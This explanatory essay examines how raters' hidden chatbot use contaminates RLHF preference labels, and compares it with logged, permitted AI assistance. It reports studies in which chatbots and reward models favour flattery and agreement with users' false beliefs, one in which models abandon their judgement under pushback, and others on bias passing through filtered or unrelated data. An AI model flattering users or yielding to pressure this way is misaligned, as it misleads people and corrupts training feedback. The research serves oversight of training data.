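*The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes labellers exchanging tricks in private WhatsApp groups, including the use of AI models to do the work. If methods spread through groups like these, AI use may be common in some projects and almost absent in others, and an industry-wide average would be a poor guide to either.

### The missing figure for preference labels

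Nearly all of these numbers are for free-text tasks, but a reward model learns from preference labels, which can be single clicks. Velutharambath and colleagues write that little is known about how chatbot use varies between types of task.

Figures for preference labels are lacking partly because some detection methods don't work on them. Classifiers examine wording and paste logs record pasted text, but a rater choosing between two responses only clicks. Developers can still use timing, screen monitoring and how often a rater agrees with a chatbot, though agreement is hard to interpret because careful people also agree with chatbots when the chatbots are right. Suppose a group of raters agrees with a particular chatbot on 79% of comparisons, and anyone who copies from it agrees every time. If unaided raters would agree 70% of the time, the share of copied answers is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 −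 0.70), or 30%. If they would agree 75% of the time, the share is only 16%. The developer therefore needs to know quite precisely how unaided people would have answered, which means finding some and watching them work. Because copying is this hard to measure, the lack of figures is not evidence that it is rare.

For short, easy comparisons, copying is probably rarer than in the summary experiments, because a chatbot saves so little time. An experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) makes this plausible. In it, 410 crowd workers labelled texts, some of them with a model's suggestion already on the screen, and the suggestions did not make them faster. A rater with a separate chatbot would first have to copy over the user's prompt and both answers. Someone who only wants to finish can click at random, which is quicker. A fourth contractor interviewed by Cox, who had worked for several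 AI companies, either clicked at random or deliberately chose the worst answer, which produces bad data but not model-contaminated data.

Raters have more reason to use a chatbot when the answers are long or technical. Comparing two legal memos or two programs properly can take an hour, while a chatbot will give an opinion in seconds. Time limits add to the temptation. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a *Guardian* report in which one rater of Google's AI products had dozens of tasks a day and ten minutes for each. In a survey of American data workers by the trade union CWA, more than half of those who received an estimated completion time said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Even a conscientious rater has a reason to ask a chatbot when there isn't enough time to finish reading.

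Low pay is a common explanation, and it surely matters where people are paid by the task, since they earn more by working faster. The CWA survey found a median wage of $15 an hour. The EPFL researchers estimated that they paid about that much, and a third or more of their workers still used a model. Higher pay gives raters more to lose if they get caught, and specialists may trust their own judgement more than a chatbot's. But higher-paid tasks also tend to be long and difficult, and those are the tasks on which a chatbot saves the most time. Recruiting for expertise has not prevented the problem, since two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which says it hires people for their expertise.

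Workers who use a chatbot are probably less likely to be caught when they choose between answers than when they write one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference comparisons usually have no true label to check a rater against, because people can legitimately prefer different answers. A supervisor can't tell whether an unusual choice came from a chatbot, carelessness or taste. Handing a task to a chatbot has also become easier. Veselovsky and colleagues expected chatbot use to spread to multiple-choice questions and image tasks, partly because tools already let workers call a model by selecting text on the page, without pasting.

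Many real rating jobs combine clicks with writing. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes one in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and critique several possible replies. A contractor who wants help with the critique has to show the chatbot the replies, and will usually see which one it rates highest. The contractor might still choose independently and use the chatbot only for the wording. But where developers require a written justification, the labels could be contaminated almost as often as the text, even though a rating alone would hardly be worth outsourcing.

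## Permitted AI assistance for raters compared with hidden chatbot use

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was starting to give its raters help from CriticGPT, a model that would point out errors in ChatGPT's answers while people rated them. Two years later, contractors working on OpenAI's models were losing their jobs for using AI help they had found themselves. In both cases a person reads a model's opinion of an answer and then submits a judgement. It seems odd to dismiss people for using such help if it improves the labels, or to supply it if it spoils them.

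Developers have a defensible reason to treat approved AI help differently from hidden chatbot use, because they can find out how the help they supply affected a rater's judgement. Several experiments show that approved help can also change that judgement a great deal.

### Errors that raters miss on their own

The case for giving raters AI help is that they miss many flaws on their own. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of longer texts. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to eight model-written criticisms, which they could adopt with a click and edit. The researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, so that they knew what there was to find. Raters with help found these flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% without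 it. Help saved no time. The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without), so raters weren't simply accepting whatever the model offered.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared CriticGPT with human code reviewers. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record them. Other contractors, from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, then reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

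Contractors who started from a review that CriticGPT had already filled in produced more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, though no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They contributed mainly by deleting many of the model's comments, and their finished reviews contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the model's.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, they showed the answer and the criticism to a person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters checked "flawless" answers without a criticism, they marked only 6% down as severely. The comparison makes the critic look better than it is, because the 24% comes from answers that the critic had picked out, and because people who read a criticism can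 be persuaded that there is a problem. But even the 6% means that some of the data rated flawless had flaws.

These results are old for AI research, and today's critic models are stronger. The results also concern finding flaws, which is only part of choosing between two answers. Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison task and found it harder to work with. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether labels made with CriticGPT's help lead to a better model, because that would have been expensive. They warned that a critic might remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones.

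### How suggestions change the labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of MIT measured how far a model's suggestions shift raters' labels toward the model's own. They mainly used 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about vaccination and community support during the Covid-19 pandemic. Five crowd workers marked which of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", applied to each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

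One group worked without help. The others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three formats: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or answer options already highlighted. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston. In all, 410 people produced more than 7,000 annotations.

Unaided workers took 54 seconds per excerpt on average, and those with GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79. They may have taken longer because they also had to rate the suggestions. Workers with help reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better or worse than unaided workers on the test questions hidden among the excerpts.

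The workers' labels changed much more than their speed. A majority of unaided workers agreed with GPT-4 on 40% of its labels, compared with 81% to 87% among workers who saw its suggestions, depending on the format. All five workers agreed on only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they had no help, but on 38% when the labels were already highlighted. These changes could mislead anyone who wanted to know what the New Yorkers had said. Unaided workers found "Basing decisions on data" in four excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive for vaccination. Workers who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19, making it tied for second most common.

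The shift also makes GPT-4 look better when testers use these labels to score it. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that match the gold labels) and recall (the share of the gold labels that the model found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Suppose people give a label to 20 excerpts and a model gives it to 30, with 10 in common. Precision is 10/30 (0.33), recall is 10/20 (0.50), and F1 is 0.40. If people see the model's suggestions first, they might give the label to 28 excerpts, 24 of which the model also labeled. Precision then rises to 0.80, recall to 0.86, and F1 to 0.83, although the model's answers haven't changed.

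In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers had seen Llama's suggestions. The largest increase for a single label was for health education and support, where GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. On a label about life after the pandemic, GPT-4 already scored 0.81 against the unaided labels, so its suggestions gave workers little to change, and the score stayed at 0.81.

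Some of the new labels may have been better. The task was ambiguous by design, unaided workers often disagreed, and a suggestion could remind someone of a label they had overlooked. People with more expertise might have resisted the suggestions more. But better labels wouldn't make the 0.79 a fair score, since GPT-4 had helped write the answers it was scored against.

The researchers chose, permitted and recorded all of this help, but the labels still depended on the model. They shifted about as much as one would fear if raters had secretly consulted GPT-4.

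### What permission adds

Because the AI assistance was permitted, the researchers could measure the problem. They knew which version of GPT-4 had made the suggestions and what instructions it had received. A developer with that knowledge can avoid scoring a model on labels that the same model helped to make. If raters use chatbots secretly, the developer doesn't know which ones, and some raters may be consulting the model being tested.

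The developer can also log the help item by item. Saunders and colleagues could report that raters edited only 15.3% of the model-written criticisms they adopted, so anyone who wants criticism in people's own words can exclude the adopted ones. A log matters for scores too. Raters in that study gave model-written summaries an average of 5.6 out of 7 without help and 4.9 with it, because they noticed more flaws. If the raters scoring one of two models secretly used a chatbot, a developer could easily mistake a 0.7-point drop like this one for a difference between the models.

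A log can't fully show how a model influenced a rater. *ROBoto2* (2025), which describes an assisted reviewing tool for clinical trials, acknowledges this limit. The tool can count every change an expert makes to the model's assessment, but the count can't establish whether seeing the assessment influenced the parts the expert left unchanged. Someone who accepts a suggestion may have been about to give the same answer anyway.

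A developer needs a comparison group that works without AI help to tell whether suggestions changed raters' labels or the raters would have agreed with them anyway. Schroeder and her colleagues could attribute the jump from 40% to more than 80% to the suggestions only because other workers had labelled the same excerpts unaided. If some of those workers had secretly consulted GPT-4, their labels would have moved toward its suggestions, and the study would have underestimated the suggestions' effect. A developer that gives some raters AI help therefore has an extra reason to stop the others from using chatbots covertly.

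### Which kinds of help mislead raters

A developer can also choose what kind of help raters get, and the choice matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, examined this using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Raters from Prolific and a fact-checking model that could search the web judged whether each sentence was accurate. The model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a single rater and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters.

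The raters' majority verdict was more accurate than the model's on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the model's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, higher than either alone.

The researchers then tried to help raters with the difficult sentences. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the fact-checking model's work. The table compares the results for six of these selections with those of the unaided raters.

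| What raters saw | When the model's verdict was right | When the model's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) | No clear change (64.0%, against 61.5% unaided) |
| The verdict alone | More accurate | No clear change |
| The verdict and a confidence level | More accurate | Less accurate |
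| Evidence, reasoning and the verdict | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong, appeared when raters saw a verdict together with something that made it more convincing, even though the screen warned them in several places that the material could be misleading. Raters with the full explanation gained the most accuracy when the model was right, but they lost enough when it was wrong that their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Only the quoted evidence improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. A larger follow-up reached 91.3% accuracy by combining majority votes from raters who had this evidence with the model's verdicts on the easier sentences.

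Raters who secretly paste a question into a chatbot will usually get a verdict with reasons, which is one of the combinations that misled people here. They could ask for evidence only, but someone in a hurry has little reason to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety research plans, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, in which case the rater would add nothing.

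AI assistance that helps raters at first can also stop helping. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted evidence no longer made a difference, and the full explanation with a confidence level now made raters less accurate. The researchers attribute the rise in unaided accuracy to practice. Raters who had started asking chatbots could produce a similar rise, which is another reason it matters whether the unaided group is using them.

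Another experiment suggests why people miss a model's errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from companies' greenhouse-gas tables. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This small extra task led them to miss more errors but also to reject fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no difference. People with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors than sceptics.

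Participants caught 82% of wrong digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. This is discouraging for developers, who mainly want a person to check the parts that take understanding. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task, according to a review of the evidence in *AI Watchdog* (2026). Quoted evidence that a rater can read in a minute meets that condition better than an argument the rater would have to reconstruct.

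### Recording a judgement before showing the AI's

Some recent projects ask raters to commit to an answer before they see any AI output. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments to teach AI agents what people consider a breach of privacy. They showed raters two actions, such as messages, that an agent might take for a user. Raters marked whether each one leaked private information or left out something the task needed, chose the better one, and explained why. After submitting their answers, they saw an AI-written comparison that listed the information in each action and pointed out what appeared in only one, without judging whether any of it should have been there. Raters could then revise their answers. The final dataset has 3,516 annotations from 599 people.

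This design involves choices about both timing and content. The comparison can help a rater notice a phone number they overlooked, but the rater still has to decide whether sharing it was wrong.

At the language-learning company Duolingo, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, labelled sentences in 11 languages by what they imply about the speaker, for example that she is a parent or a vegetarian. They cite Schroeder's results among their reasons for having annotators decide before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed a random sample of labels and selected cases where the model and the annotator disagreed. Reviewing disagreements saves effort, but with yes-or-no labels, every correction replaces the annotator's label with the model's, and an error that both make will surface only in the random sample. The team limited this drift toward the model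 by keeping the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Even the annotators' first judgements had some model influence, because GPT-4o had helped experts develop the annotation guidelines.

An AI's recommendation can still sway people who have already formed their own opinion. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, both alone and with an AI's recommendation. On average, their assisted estimates lay 51% of the way from their own figure to the AI's, so an expert who said 40% alone and then saw an AI recommendation of 60% would settle at about 50%. This could be sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert. *AI Watchdog* reports that making people commit first, or otherwise interrupting automatic acceptance, reduces over-reliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But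 three interventions of this general kind failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

The more dependable benefit is a record of the same rater's judgement of the same item before and after AI help. If the developer stores both answers, it can use the earlier one when it needs independence and the later one when it needs accuracy, and the difference between them measures the influence of the help. A developer that keeps only the revised answers loses most of this benefit.

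Recording a rater's first answer does not capture their independent judgment if they consulted a private chatbot before giving it. The label would then look more trustworthy than an ordinary one, because the developer has a procedure that is supposed to guarantee its independence. Tamber and colleagues used a language model to flag vague or otherwise poor explanations, reviewed the raters it flagged most, and removed those whose work was bad. They also removed people who had clearly rushed. But chatbots are good at writing specific explanations, so a check like this seems more likely to catch an honest rater who writes carelessly than one who secretly asks a chatbot for a detailed rationale.

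### Telling the rater and telling the user of the data

AI help can be disclosed to the rater or to the person who later uses the data, but only disclosure to the latter affects whether the data is contaminated. In Schroeder's experiment, telling workers that the suggestions came from AI had no notable effect on how helpful they found them, and the workers still adopted most of the suggestions.

Raters may know about AI assistance when the people using their data do not, or the other way around. The workers who saw a list headed only "Suggested tags" did not know that a model had written it, but the researchers did, so the data did not mislead them. In the earlier hypothetical, the data vendor lets its workers use a chatbot but doesn't tell the buyer, so the workers know about the assistance and the buyer does not.

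*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Skywork AI had people check a small set of preference labels, which then guided AI models in labelling a much larger set. The guidelines let raters consult search engines and language models from at least five companies, but forbid them to rely completely on a model and make them responsible for the final choice. The researchers disclose this and write that they "still consider this process 'human annotation'". Someone who receives the labels described only as "human-verified" would not know to take the AI assistance into account. Because raters could choose between so many models, even Skywork would need a record of each choice to know which model had influenced which label.

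The help seems to have improved the labels. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, then added three batches of data, each checked by the same raters in a different way. Data checked without help raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when raters also saw model-written notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they followed the full guidelines, which included search engines and chatbots. The batches could differ by up to 0.6 points before any checking, so the notes may have had little effect, but the gain from the full guidelines is too large to be explained by differences between batches.

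Another of their comparisons is harder to interpret. On questions with an objective answer, people without AI tools agreed with the gold labels 81% of the time, while language models combined with human checking agreed 87% of the time. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the unaided people were less accurate, because the raters who made the gold labels had used AI tools, which gives an advantage to any method that also uses them. Readers can recognize this problem only if they know how the gold labels were made.

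### When the hidden model is the better one

Raters who secretly use an excellent chatbot may produce better labels than raters with a mediocre approved tool, or with none. Results from Skywork and Google DeepMind make this plausible. Skywork's raters did best when they could use leading chatbots. In Google DeepMind's case, a rater who secretly copied a model as good as the fact-checker would have been right almost 88% of the time instead of 75%, while the approved explanations made practised raters do worse.

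Higher average accuracy might not help the developer. Google DeepMind's researchers already had the fact-checking model and needed people only for the 280 sentences that were difficult for it. If raters had copied the model's verdicts on those sentences, their accuracy would have fallen from 71.3% to 60.5%, and the combined score would have fallen from 89.3% to 87.7%, the model's score on its own. If they had copied a better chatbot, the score might have risen. A developer who has only the labels can't tell which of these happened.

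A log of raters' AI use also helps if a chatbot turns out to have a serious fault, such as rating confident answers above correct ones, because the developer can find the labels it influenced and have people redo them. Without a log, the developer has to keep or discard all the labels. If raters do have a better model on their phones than on their work screens, the developer would gain by approving it, or by buying AI feedback directly for a fraction of the price. The objection is therefore a good argument for better tools and more sensible rules, but it only weakly supports letting raters hide their chatbot use.

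This reply assumes that developers who permit AI help also record it and measure its effect. A company that shows its raters AI suggestions but keeps no log and never compares the results with unaided ratings knows little more about its labels than a company whose raters secretly use chatbots. Good practice requires that someone can check how the help affects the labels, and permission matters because it makes that check possible.

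### What the rules cost raters

The distinction between permitted AI assistance and hidden chatbot use can look arbitrary to a rater. OpenAI built CriticGPT because people struggle to judge work beyond their skill, and raters who turn to a chatbot often have the same problem. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the survey behind the $15 median wage mentioned earlier, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had inadequate training. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay when no tasks were available. At the median of 29 paid hours a week, $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year. The survey covered 160 American workers and a union helped run it, so these figures may not be typical.

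Pay can also fall at short notice. VnExpress's *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* relays reports that in November 2025 Mercor ended a project involving thousands of contractors and offered them places on another at $16 an hour, down from $21. Mercor said the new project would provide steadier work.

Raters accused of breaking the rules may have little chance to defend themselves. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an Outlier worker who compared two models' answers to a prompt. After the worker earned about $20 to $30, the platform sent an email about a policy breach and suspended the account. The worker got no proper explanation and no pay. The alleged breach may not have involved AI, and Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions.

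Mistaken accusations can be common even when reviewers are fairly good at spotting chatbot use. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 raters secretly use a chatbot. Reviewers correctly suspect 60 of them and wrongly suspect 5% of the 900 honest raters, or 45 people. This means 43% of the 105 suspects have done nothing wrong. Dismissing all the suspects would remove 60 covert users and 45 honest raters, and leave 40 covert users in place.

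Approved and logged help would make some of these guesses unnecessary, since raters who have a good tool have less reason to hide another one. Developers would still need some raters to work unaided, as a comparison group and for judgements that have to be independent. Those raters need enough time and training to do the task without a chatbot, and they have a reason to use one if their supplier pays for neither.

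## How an assisting model's biases reach the trained model

Suppose raters compare two answers that give the same correct information, but answer A begins by praising the user's question. Unaided raters choose A 45% of the time, and a popular chatbot chooses it 90% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from that chatbot, A wins 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 90% = 58.5% of the comparisons. The labels then show a preference for flattery, even though unaided raters slightly prefer the answer without it.

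If the same 30% of labels were coin flips, A would win 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 50% = 46.5% of comparisons, and B would still be ahead. B's smaller lead would be harder to detect, so the developer would need about twice as many labels to be equally sure that B is ahead. When a chatbot produces that 30% instead, collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

The stronger a preference is, the more labels must be copied to reverse it. In this example, copying more than 11% of the labels is enough. If unaided raters chose A only 20% of the time, it would take 43%.

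### From labels to rewards to answers

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the general form of this calculation. If an influence acts on a share f of the labels and moves the probability of choosing A by δ, then A's overall share moves from p₀ to

p₀ + f × δ

In the example, this is 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.585. They write about stress, and suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to reward emotionally validating answers. This is a hypothesis with illustrative numbers and no measurements yet, but the same algebra applies when the influence is a chatbot.

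Turned around, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the gap between the two scores that a reward model learns if it fits the labels exactly, where P is A's share of them:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

A developer then trains the language model to score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With a penalty of strength λ, ideal training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp((r_A − r_B) / λ). The last column of the table uses λ = 0.2 for illustration, with a starting model that writes A and B equally often.

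| Source of the labels | A's share of the labels | Reward difference, r_A − r_B | A's share of the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters only | 45% | −0.20 | 27% |
| 30% coin flips | 46.5% | −0.14 | 33% |
| 30% copied from the chatbot | 58.5% | +0.34 | 85% |

Training amplifies whichever preference the reward model has learned, so a modest majority in the labels becomes a stronger tendency in the trained model. A weaker penalty amplifies it further. The result also depends on the model's starting rate, so a model that began by flattering users in 2% of these answers would reach only about 10% with the same rewards.

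The table shows only one pair of answers. A real reward model learns from many thousands of pairs, so it tends to reward a feature that the preferred answers share, such as praise for the user, wherever it appears.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested the last step with publicly available reward models. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all. On 30 to 40% of the prompts, agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the kept answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

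### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the damage by deliberately corrupting labels in Anthropic's early comparison data, which has about 160,000 pairs. Wu marked the rejected answer as the preferred one in a chosen share of the pairs, so the corrupted labels were swapped rather than written by a chatbot. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

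The reward signal is the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Random swaps halved it at 16% corruption in the smaller model and at 33% in the larger one. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, hardly changed. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption and by 4.5 points at 30%.

Both results are to be expected from noise. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, swapping 30% of the labels at random leaves it with 62%. The learned gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but the answer still scores higher, which is all accuracy measures. Developers who watch only accuracy would miss most of the loss. Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, an uncorrupted reward model scored the picks no higher than random ones, even though the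 corrupted model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers.

Accuracy would be an even worse guide when labels are copied. Developers usually test a reward model on labels from the same raters who supplied the training data, so the test labels contain the same copying. In the flattery example, a reward model that correctly ranks B first matches 55% of the unaided labels, while one that wrongly ranks A first matches 58.5% of the contaminated labels, so accuracy would rise as the ranking got worse.

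Wu also compared swapping only the closest calls with swapping only the clearest cases. At 30% corruption, the smaller reward model ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from an uncorrupted model when Wu swapped the closest calls, and 23% when Wu swapped the clearest cases. Raters are probably also most tempted to ask a chatbot about close calls, where a small influence is enough to change the order.

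Wu's percentages don't translate directly into contamination rates, because a chatbot often gives the label that the rater would have chosen anyway. If it agrees with unaided raters on 70% of comparisons, a contamination rate of 30% changes only 9% of the labels. However, those changes may be biased in the same direction, unlike random swaps. Both reward models were small, and the larger one tolerated more corruption, so leading developers' reward models may tolerate even more.

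A different experiment by Wu bears on whether raters would notice that a label wasn't theirs. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and, for some pairs, explained their choice on the next page. For four of the pairs, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not object in 91% of these 200 cases. About a fifth of the explanations drew on the contents of the rejected answer. A third described the answer the person had actually chosen, so people often kept some memory of their choice.

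The page showed only one answer, whereas professional rating tools often keep both on screen, which should make a swap easier to notice. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that asking raters to confirm or explain their labels would catch many labels that did not come from the raters themselves.

### Length, lists and flattery

A copied label distorts the data more when the chatbot's preferences are further from people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap for five features of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three chatbot models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet)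 judged the same kinds of pairs.

People chose the more flattering answer about 50% of the time, while the chatbots chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. If 30% of labels came from a chatbot that chose flattery 80% of the time, the share of labels favoring the flattering answer would rise from 50% to 59%, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.36 in that answer's favor. The chatbots also preferred long and vague answers much more than people did. All three models are now old, and newer ones may have different preferences.

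The study's reward models are an example of how a small bias in the labels can grow. In a sample of their training data, when only one of two answers used jargon, that answer was preferred 54% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models' choices about jargon differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Across the five features, exaggerating a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and fairly strongly positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

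Flattery was an exception, because the reward models favoured it about as much as people did and only the chatbots favoured it more. A rater who lets a chatbot choose could therefore introduce a bias towards flattery that the developer's existing reward model doesn't have.

Flattery can also affect the label through the rater's question. Wu asked 13 models to choose the better of two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched 91% of the time. A rater who writes "I think B is better, do you agree?" may therefore get back their own first impression with reasons to support it. The resulting label is closer to the rater's view than one copied from the chatbot, but the chatbot hasn't really checked it. Two raters with opposite first impressions could both become more confident.

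### Favouring related models

Models that judge text tend to favour their own writing, which researchers call self-preference or egocentric bias. In ordinary preference labelling, both answers usually come from the model being trained, but a rater's chatbot can still favour the one that reads more like its own writing. If the rater copies the chatbot's choices, the labels would push the trained model toward the chatbot's style.

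A related bias appears when a judge scores a model that learned from the judge's text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 to each write answers to the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge the students against each other.

The preference leakage score compares two judges. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the average of this excess for the two judges, each rating its own student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 24% with one type of student and 28% with another. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. Those two judges may still have been biased, since the score only measures differences between judges and they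 may have shared the same preferences.

The bias weakened as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training text. It was 24% when the same model did both, 9% when the judge was a close relative of the writer, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 3% when the judge was a more distant version from the same company. The score was still 19 to 22% when the student's training text came from an intermediate model that had been trained on the judge's text.

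The training method also mattered. Students trained on the larger models' written answers scored 24%, while those trained on the larger models' preference labels scored 5%. This suggests that a rater who copies a model's preference passes on much less of its bias than one who pastes in a whole answer. When the training data mixed model-written and human-written answers, the bias grew with the model-written share, and the researchers found no threshold below which it disappeared.

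Style seems to cause much of the bias. The judges could not reliably identify their own student models' work, but a small classifier trained to tell three students apart was right 82% of the time, so the students had picked up detectable patterns. When another model rewrote the students' answers in a different style, one score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Subjective questions also produced more bias than mathematical ones, which fits this explanation.

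The effect looks small on public leaderboards. GPT-4, the judge on one leaderboard, ranked itself one place higher than human voters ranked it on another. It ranked three Vicuna-family models, which had learned from OpenAI's models, an average of 1.33 places higher than the voters did. This comparison covers only four models, and the leaderboards differ in other ways. The risk is greatest when raters use the same chatbot to write example answers and to judge the model that learned from them, because the model would then score well partly for resembling the chatbot.

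### Political and cultural slant

The evidence for political and cultural slant is less direct, because it comes mostly from experiments in which researchers planted the slant. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes how Draganov and colleagues gave a model a bias, had it write short answers to ordinary questions, and removed every answer that mentioned the subject of the bias. Models trained on the remaining answers, including models from other companies, still acquired the bias. None of the filters that Draganov's team tested could reliably find or remove it, even when the filter was set to look for that bias.

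The planted biases concerned Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin, Catholicism, New York and the United Kingdom. Jürß and Liò found that they could often identify a bias's subject by averaging over a whole dataset. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for unbiased answers to the same prompt, and looked for the terms closest to the average difference. A term related to the true subject was among the 20 closest in 97% of cases when they had a clean version of the model that wrote the data, and in 57% when they didn't know which model had written it.

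A developer that doesn't know which chatbots its raters used has no clean version to subtract. The models also expressed the same bias in different vocabulary. For the United Kingdom, GPT-4.1's text leaned toward words like "telly" and "bloke", and Gemma's toward "Antiques" and "Vintage". Raters who reword a chatbot's text may still pass on its bias. Jürß and Liò cite an experiment in which a bias survived faithful paraphrasing.

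These datasets were a worst case, because a model with a single deliberate bias wrote all of the text. The results show that a model can pass on a bias through harmless-looking answers, but they don't show which biases an everyday chatbot has or how strong they are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Santy and colleagues which found that both datasets and models agree disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. If that also holds for the chatbots that raters consult, copying would do the most harm where a developer has deliberately recruited raters from outside those groups. If ten raters in Nairobi each ask the same chatbot whether a joke is offensive, their answers may be close to an American graduate's opinion, but the developer would record them as Kenyan opinions.

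Preference labels could pass on a political slant in the same way as flattery, and the effect can be calculated the same way. On a contested question where people split evenly, a chatbot that takes one side 70% of the time would raise that side's share of the labels from 50% to 56% at a contamination rate of 30%. No published study in this line of research has traced an everyday chatbot's political slant from covertly copied labels to a trained model.

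### Traits in data that looks unrelated

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pass on a trait through data with no apparent connection to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls.

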